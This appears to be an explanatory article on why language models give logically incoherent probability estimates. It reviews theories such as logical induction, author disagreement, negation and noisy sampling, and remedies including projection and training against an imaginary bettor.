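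A tester can check small groups of claims instead of the whole set. With 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can check easily. Dragonevskiy orders these tests by group size, with each at least as strict as the one before, and proposes training models against bettors restricted to groups of a given size. Checking only groups smaller than the whole set can miss an inconsistency. If a model gives 0.11 to each of ten mutually exclusive claims, any nine add up to 0.99 and pass, but all ten add up to 1.10, which is over the limit of 1.

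The complexity of the problems explains very little of the incoherence in the tests above. The answers 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 break a rule that can be checked by adding two numbers, and the 14 stock-return events involve only four possibilities. Such cases are difficult because the model answers each question without access to the others.

### Credence in unproved claims

If full coherence is out of reach, a theory of rational credence for limited reasoners needs another standard. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one for claims that arithmetic already settles but that a reasoner may not have had time to work out, such as "the trillionth digit of pi after the decimal point is 7". A credence of 0.1 in that claim seems sensible, even though an ideal reasoner would give it 0 or 1.

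They describe a market in mathematical claims that runs for an unlimited number of days:

1. Each day, a theorem prover adds newly proved claims to a public list.
2. The market sets a price from 0 to 1 for each claim, and this price serves as the reasoner's credence. A share pays 1 if the claim is true.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.
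4. Each day, the value of a trader's shares depends on which truth values the proved claims still leave open. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits them. This criterion is weaker than the Dutch book standard because it covers only bettors with limited computing power and allows mistakes that they can't exploit for ever.

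On any given day, the prices may be incoherent. The market may give 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "not A", or price a long tautology at 0.8 because the theorem prover has not reached it. But if the prices of A and "not A" kept adding up to 1.1, a simple trader could sell both repeatedly and make unlimited profits. The criterion rules this out, so the total must approach 1. For the same reason, the price of "A or B" can't stay below the price of A by any fixed amount.

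Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every price converges to a limit, and that the limits together form a coherent probability distribution. The price of each provable claim approaches 1, and that of each refutable claim approaches 0. If the system can neither prove nor refute a claim, the limit of its price is strictly between 0 and 1. If a fast program generates a series of theorems, one for each day, the market's price for each theorem on its day approaches 1 as the days pass, even when the proofs take far longer to find. For a series of distant digits of pi in which no trader can find a pattern, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1.

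The theory shows that a reasoner can have sensible credences in unproved mathematics without being logically omniscient. But its guarantees apply only in the long run and give no useful deadline for a particular incoherence to disappear. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use. One day's answers also can't show that a language model fails the criterion, because any finite set of incoherent credences is compatible with meeting it later.

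## Why language models are incoherent and what reduces it

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why language models have incoherent credences. Training text comes from people who disagree, models may misrepresent the word "not", and their judgements may behave like estimates from a few noisy samples. Each cause would produce a different pattern of errors, so tests can help to tell them apart. The choice of repair also depends on the cause, since averaging repeated answers, for example, removes only random errors.

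### Authors who disagree

In the longest phase of training, developers reward a language model for giving a high probability to whatever the author of a text wrote next. Dragonevskiy proved in September 2026 that a model can do this perfectly and still be incoherent. The proof uses an imaginary collection of texts by two authors:

1. Half of the texts are by an author who always asserts A, and half are by an author who always asserts "not A".
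2. The first author writes in a formal style with probability (1 + r)/2 and in a casual style with probability (1 − r)/2. The second author does the reverse. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how closely style is tied to author.
3. By Bayes' rule, a formal text has a probability of (1 + r)/2 of being by the first author. A perfect predictor therefore gives A that probability when someone asks in the formal style.
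4. When someone asks in the casual style, the predictor gives A a probability of (1 − r)/2.

If r is 0.2, the predictor gives A a probability of 0.6 in the formal style and 0.4 in the casual style. A bettor can sell it a ticket on A for 0.6, buy one back for 0.4, and keep 0.2 whether or not A is true. Dragonevskiy gives the guaranteed profit as r, which is the bettor's total gain. The bettor trades two tickets, so the arbitrage profit per unit staked is r/2.

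Within either style, the predictor's probabilities for A and "not A" add up to 1, so it is coherent. Its answers are incoherent only when compared across styles. More text or a larger model would not help, because the predictor already predicts perfectly.

One can object that the predictor has made no mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing and a rational reader uses evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that users choose the style of their questions freely. Someone who asks about the World Cup in formal English and then in slang has given the model no information about football, so the answer should not change.

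The reply is right about chatbots, but it limits what the theorem shows. The predictor's 0.6 is the correct probability that a formal text goes on to assert A. It becomes a mistake only when someone treats it as a credence in A. So the theorem describes a mismatch between what developers train a model to do and what people use it for, not faulty reasoning inside the model. The theorem also doesn't cover the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and Dragonevskiy has no estimate of r for real training text.

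Dragonevskiy looked for the effect in four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) that had received such further training, presenting the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The mean profit from betting across the two formats was 0.151 per unit staked for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.064 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.070 for SmolLM3-3B. These gaps fit the theorem, but one would also expect them if a model understood one language better than the other. Dragonevskiy noticed them only after the planned test, which pooled several rules within each format, had found little incoherence in any of the models.

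Incoherence varied widely by subject. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit from bets on negations and paraphrases was zero for capital cities, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. When a model has no firm answer about a river, small differences in wording may determine its answer, even if every author in its training text agreed.

The theorem also does not explain a large part of the incoherence. In the Russian format alone, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.472 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, close to the maximum of 0.5. It should have been zero under the two-author argument, because both questions were in the same format. Dragonevskiy attributes such failures to a separate problem with negation.

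### The representation of "not"

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models are bound to make logical errors with negation, whatever the facts are. They call an answer a "strong hallucination" if the model gives it a probability significantly different from any that a coherent believer could give.

Their proof starts from the fact that a language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings of words it could produce. Coherent credences in A and "not A" add up to exactly 1, but the model's probabilities for those two strings add up to less than 1 if any other string gets some of the total. Logical truths cause a similar problem. "Not both Q and not Q" should have probability 1 for every claim Q, but the many strings of this form have to share a total of 1.

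The proof's arithmetic is correct, but the probability of a string is not a credence. "A UEFA team will win the 2030 World Cup" has a tiny probability as a piece of text because a writer could write so many other things, including the same forecast in other words. Researchers usually ask a model about A and "not A" in separate questions, so the two "yes" answers belong to separate distributions. The proof doesn't rule out probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" to A and 0.4 for "yes" to "not A", which add up to 1. If it applied to such answers, their total would always be below 1, but Li and colleagues found average totals of 1.054 both for Jev and for the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote out.

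Asher and Bhar also propose a mechanism, which is that a standard language model treats "not" like any other word, as one more item in a weighted sum. They think it should instead act as an operation on the words it governs. To support this, they compared how BERT, a language model from 2018, represents pairs such as "there was a red car" and "there was no red car". They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarities were between 0.986 and 1, so "no" hardly changed the representation.

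After Asher and Bhar trained BERT to answer questions, the similarity in its larger version fell to between 0.34 and 0.38, and that version answered every question of this kind correctly. The training did not change the architecture, so the architecture alone does not prevent a model from representing negation. Other errors persisted. BERT gave the word "school" to complete both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a …" and the same sentence with "not" added. A related model, RoBERTa-large, gave the same word for both sentences in 1,038 of 2,926 such pairs before the training and in 743 after it.

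Difficulty with "not" explains much less of the incoherence in Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities of "yes", which were too low even for "either Y or Z". The violations of negation complementarity were largest for the label "entailment", at 0.477 on average, and smallest for "contradiction" and "negative", at 0.105 and 0.114. Negating the last two labels creates double negatives, which should be the hardest cases if "not" caused the incoherence.

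The direction of the error also depends on how the probability is obtained. For statements of the form "the label is not X", Qwen's probability of "yes" was 0.169 too low on average, while the probability it wrote out was 0.046 too high. A single faulty representation of "not" would not easily produce both errors. Jang and colleagues' probes likewise recovered a model's original judgement even when negating the question had changed the model's answer.

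### Noisy samples and a pull towards one half

Zhu and Griffiths explain incoherence with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, someone asked for the probability of rain imagines N days and counts the wet ones. The person then moves the result towards 0.5, to allow for how little a small sample shows. If x of the N imagined days are wet, the answer is (x + β)/(N + 2β), where β sets the strength of the pull. When the person's underlying credence is θ, the answer averages

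(Nθ + β) ÷ (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this comes to 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying credences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 then lead to average answers of 0.18, 0.58 and 0.82. The underlying credences can be perfectly coherent while the answers are not:

| Claims | Coherent total | Average total with N = 8 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, "not A" | 1 | 1 |
| Three alternatives of which exactly one is true | 1 | 1.1 |
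| A, plus "B and not A", minus "A or B" | 0 | 0.1 |

The pull cancels out for a claim and its negation, because it raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other. It doesn't cancel in a sum that adds more answers than it subtracts. Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern in their eight sums. The theory also implies that repeated answers to a question vary most when they are near 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths asked their models each question five times and found this too, with larger models varying less.

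A rival theory, in which people misread some of their samples at random, leads to the same patterns, and the data from language models cannot distinguish the two theories. The connection to language models is also speculative. Zhu and Griffiths argue that predicting the next word resembles Bayesian inference about a hidden probability, but their argument treats the words of a prompt as interchangeable observations, and they admit this assumption may not hold for individual tokens.

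Jev's answers also test the sampling formula. Its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels add up to 1.141 on average, and under the formula the excess of 0.141 equals β/(N + 2β). The formula then gives an average of 0.620 for both "either Y or Z" and "not X". Jev averaged 0.624 for the first but 0.674 for the second. The formula also gives no probability below 0.141, its value when x is 0, yet Jev often gave 0.1 or less. The formula therefore fits some of Jev's averages well but not its individual answers. It doesn't fit Qwen's probabilities of "yes" at all, because they total only 0.71 for the three labels and the formula's total can't be below 1.

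Averaging repeated answers should remove the random part of the error but leave the pull towards 0.5. The arbitrage profit from averaged answers can never exceed the mean profit from the separate sets of answers, but the profit fell only modestly when Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging made almost no difference for Jev.

A pull towards 0.5 does not explain all of the lasting incoherence. On the questions in *Latent Coherence* that gave verbal evidence about claims with several linked parts, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were on average 0.32 lower in log-odds than those rebuilt from its other answers, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's were 0.19 higher. If the two models had similar underlying credences, a pull towards 0.5 would have shifted both gaps in the same direction. Their lasting incoherence probably has causes specific to each model and question.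 Averaging several answers should help more with GLM 5.3, because its gaps came mostly from rewording noise.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

The simplest remedy is to ask all the linked questions in one prompt, but the developer must know in advance which questions are linked. A developer can also leave conflicting answers in place and reason from them with a paraconsistent logic. Otherwise, the developer has to change either the answers or the model.

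Two early systems enforced consistency among a model's assertions by changing its answers at the time of answering. BeliefBank (Nora Kassner and colleagues, 2021) added a memory for the model's beliefs. ConCoRD (Eric Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another.

The usual way to correct incoherent credences is to replace them with the nearest coherent set, which is called projection. A program takes the model's credences and a list of the logical relations between the claims, and returns new credences that obey those relations. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the general theorem that justifies projection and underlies the accuracy argument for coherence. Projection reduces the squared error by at least the square of the distance moved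 in every possible outcome.

Their example has a credence of 0.95 in one event and 0.55 in a second event that must happen if the first does, just as "A or B" must be true if A is. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08 from the original pair. If both claims are true, the total squared error falls from 0.205 to 0.125, exactly the guaranteed minimum reduction. If only "A or B" is true, the error falls by much more, from 1.105 to 0.625.

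The theorem holds for every proper scoring rule, but each rule has its own measure of distance. The logarithmic rule, for example, penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Under it, the nearest coherent credences in this example are about 0.83 for both claims, because the calculation averages log-odds instead of probabilities. A developer therefore has to choose a scoring rule before correcting any credences. Predd and colleagues assumed that a small change in credence never makes the score jump. Pruss (2021) replaced this assumption with a weaker one in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* and proved that no weaker condition is enough.

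Dragonevskiy extends this result to partial repairs. When there are many claims, finding the nearest fully coherent set of credences can be too hard, but a program can enforce only the rules that link small groups of claims. The true answers also satisfy those rules, so moving to the nearest credences that satisfy them still reduces the total squared error, whichever claims turn out to be true. A developer who can run only a few checks can therefore apply them without increasing that error.

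In Dragonevskiy's experiment, forcing pairs of paraphrases to agree lowered an untrained model's accuracy from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns squared error, while accuracy counts yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.52 in one wording and 0.30 in another. If a credence above 0.5 counts as a yes, only the first verdict is right. After projection both credences are 0.41, so both verdicts are wrong, although the total squared error has fallen from 0.720 to 0.696. In the same experiment, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent when claims were reconciled with their negations.

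Asher and Bhar correct negation more directly. Their program queries the model only on sentences without "not" and subtracts each probability from 1 to get the probability of the negated sentence. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is …" with Paris at 0.8, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. The program then gives 0.2 to "The capital of France is not Paris", 0.85 to the negated sentence with Toulouse and 0.95 to the one with Marseille. These add up to 2, as they should, because exactly two of the three negated sentences are true if one of the cities is the capital.

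With this method, Llama-2 7B's accuracy on inferences containing negation rose from 43 to 72 per cent on one set of problems and from 71 to 80 per cent on another. But the program has to identify which words "not" applies to. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" denies that he was sleeping but not that his shoes were blue. In a test on the second set, with correct answers supplied for the positive sentences, the full method was right 94 per cent of the time and a version that ignored this distinction was right 85 per cent of the time. Errors about positive sentences also carry over to their negations, since a wrong 0.9 for A becomes a wrong 0.1 for "not A".

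### Training on logical constraints

Correction has to be repeated for every new set of answers, whereas training is meant to make the model's separate answers coherent from the start. Developers train a model by adjusting it to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. To penalize breaking a logical rule, they can add a term to the loss, such as the square of P(A) + P(¬A) − 1. This requires computing time and a set of claims with known logical relations, which takes work to assemble. The model may also learn to follow the rules only for claims like those in training.

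Dragonevskiy places several earlier projects in this tradition. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson (2023) trained models on artificial texts to make their credences coherent. Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari (2024) used a loss tied to a fixed set of facts and rules. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) penalised models for answering paraphrases of the same question differently.

Interest in consistency as a training goal has grown since then. In 2026, Itamar Pres and colleagues published a position paper calling on developers to optimise language models for self-consistency, and a method called Self-CTRL that does so by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Dragonevskiy says the method rewards agreement among a model's samples, not probabilistic coherence across related claims. A model that answers "yes" every time to both A and "not A" gives perfectly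 consistent answers to each question, even though the two answers contradict each other.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the arbitrage profit as a penalty on a whole group of answers. Because the calculation is exact and does not require knowing any outcomes, developers would not need a second model to judge the answers. Andrews and Sarkar have not tried this. According to *Latent Coherence*, the research organisation LawZero plans to train a system called Scientist AI with a penalty for assigning inconsistent probabilities to possible explanations of the same data.

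Developers can train a model for calibration by scoring single answers against outcomes, but Matta, Naphade and Zou found that common methods of improving calibration left logical violations unchanged. Jev's developer says it used reinforcement learning to train the model for calibrated decisions, and Jev was more coherent than either readout of Qwen3.8-27B in the negation test. The comparison doesn't show that this training was the reason, because Jev's architecture is not public and the two models may differ in many other ways.

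### Training against a bettor

The most detailed training experiments come from the same preprint as the two-author theorem, which nobody has formally reviewed. Dragonevskiy, the preprint's only author, set criteria for success before each main experiment but kept them in private files rather than in an outside registry.

The method adds the gain of an imaginary bettor to the model's loss. For a claim and its negation in one format, the bettor gains |P(A) + P(¬A) − 1|/2 per unit staked. For the same claim in two formats, the gain is half the difference between the two probabilities. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on yes-or-no questions with known answers, with and without this penalty, then tested it on new claims. The table also includes a later version with a calibration term, which penalises the squared error of the model's credences in claims of known truth:

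| Measure on new claims | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit, same claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

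The column for the bettor without the calibration term averages four training runs from the first experiment, and the columns for the other two trained models average ten runs each from the second. A chain of comparisons is a problem such as "Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl. Is Anna older than Carl?"

Two of the four runs without the calibration term collapsed, with accuracy on the chains no better than guessing, which the averages don't show. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, every credence is 0.5. In the other, the credences are extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. The bettor gains nothing in either case, so the penalty does nothing to prevent them.

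With the calibration term, eight of the ten runs met the criterion for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The calibration term may not fully explain this result, because in the second experiment Dragonevskiy also saved several versions of the model during each run and used a fixed rule to keep the best one.

A later experiment used the calibration term without the bettor. The median profit on negations fell from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the bettor lowered it to 0.0015, so the calibration term accounts for part of the improvement. Across formats, the calibration term alone didn't reduce the profit, which averaged 0.137 against 0.116 for training on facts only, so making the two formats agree required the bettor. This fits the point, drawn from the two-author theorem, that ordinary training never compares answers across contexts, though it doesn't show that disagreement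 among authors caused the gap.

Ordinary training on facts also made some inconsistencies worse. The average profit from bets on transitivity (if x is higher than y and y is higher than z, then x is higher than z) rose from 0.004 to 0.020 when the model trained on facts alone. It fell to 0.0015 when training included the bettor and the calibration term, even though the penalty did not cover these bets.

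In these experiments, a formula identified the valid bets for the bettor. That information would not be available in free text. Dragonevskiy therefore also trained a small network to choose among four valid bets and four decoys, using only the prices and surface features such as shared words. By the end of training, the network put 75 per cent of its stakes on valid bets, up from about 50 per cent. The language model became about as coherent as it had with the formula, but its accuracy on chains was lower, at 73.5 per cent.

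Results for Qwen2.5-7B were less stable. The median profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero and the mean profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of four runs collapsed to 51.3 per cent accuracy on facts. Four further runs used a weaker bettor or a stronger calibration term, and none collapsed. In Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family, training cut the profit across formats from 0.125 to 0.061. Its accuracy on facts was 82.2 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent after training on facts alone.

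Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no measured incoherence, pooled over several rules, but it also expressed almost no uncertainty. Dragonevskiy scored each answer from 0 for a credence of 0.5 to 1 for complete certainty. Nearly all the answers scored close to 1, and for every rule at least nine in ten scored 0.70 or more, meaning a credence of about 0.95 or higher, or 0.05 or lower. Many of the questions were about invented things, for which 0.5 would have been the honest answer.

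Confidence of this kind can make a model look coherent. A model that answered "no" to everything with complete certainty would satisfy the rules for paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity, and would fail only on negation. Larger models may therefore appear more coherent partly because they are more certain without justification. SmolLM3-3B did not follow this pattern, since it was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

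The evidence that a bettor can train coherence into small models is encouraging, especially because the effect carried over to a second model family and to a new phrase for negation. For Phi-3.5-mini, the median profit on "it is false that", which was absent from training, was 0.005 after training with the bettor and 0.126 after training on facts alone. But the training and test claims came from the same templates, and the method has not been tested on ordinary text or on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

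### Coherence without accuracy

Suppose a model is certain that Brazil will win the 2030 World Cup. It assigns probability 0 to forecast A, that a UEFA team will win, and 1 to "not A". If it also assigns every other claim 1 or 0 according to whether the claim is true in a single complete and consistent account of the world, its credences are coherent and no bettor can guarantee a profit against it.

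If Spain then wins, the model's squared errors on A and "not A" add up to 2, the worst possible result. A model that gave 0.62 to A and 0.45 to "not A" would be incoherent, but its squared errors would add up to only 0.35. Projection would not change the certain model's credences, because they are already coherent. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about a consistent believer in a flat Earth, whom nobody can exploit by logic alone.

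Evidence about the world has to come from a source other than the bettor. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, it came from the questions with known answers and from the calibration term. For the World Cup, it could come from results, injuries and the records of past forecasts. Training against a bettor won't teach a model a fact it lacks, and if the model has to answer anyway, it may invent something consistent with its other answers.

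Consistency checks can therefore expose errors, but passing them does not show that a model's answers are correct. In *Latent Coherence*, even when a model's direct and rebuilt answers agreed to within 0.1 in log-odds, the direct answers missed the true probability by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model. Near a probability of 50%, that is roughly 5 to 10 percentage points.
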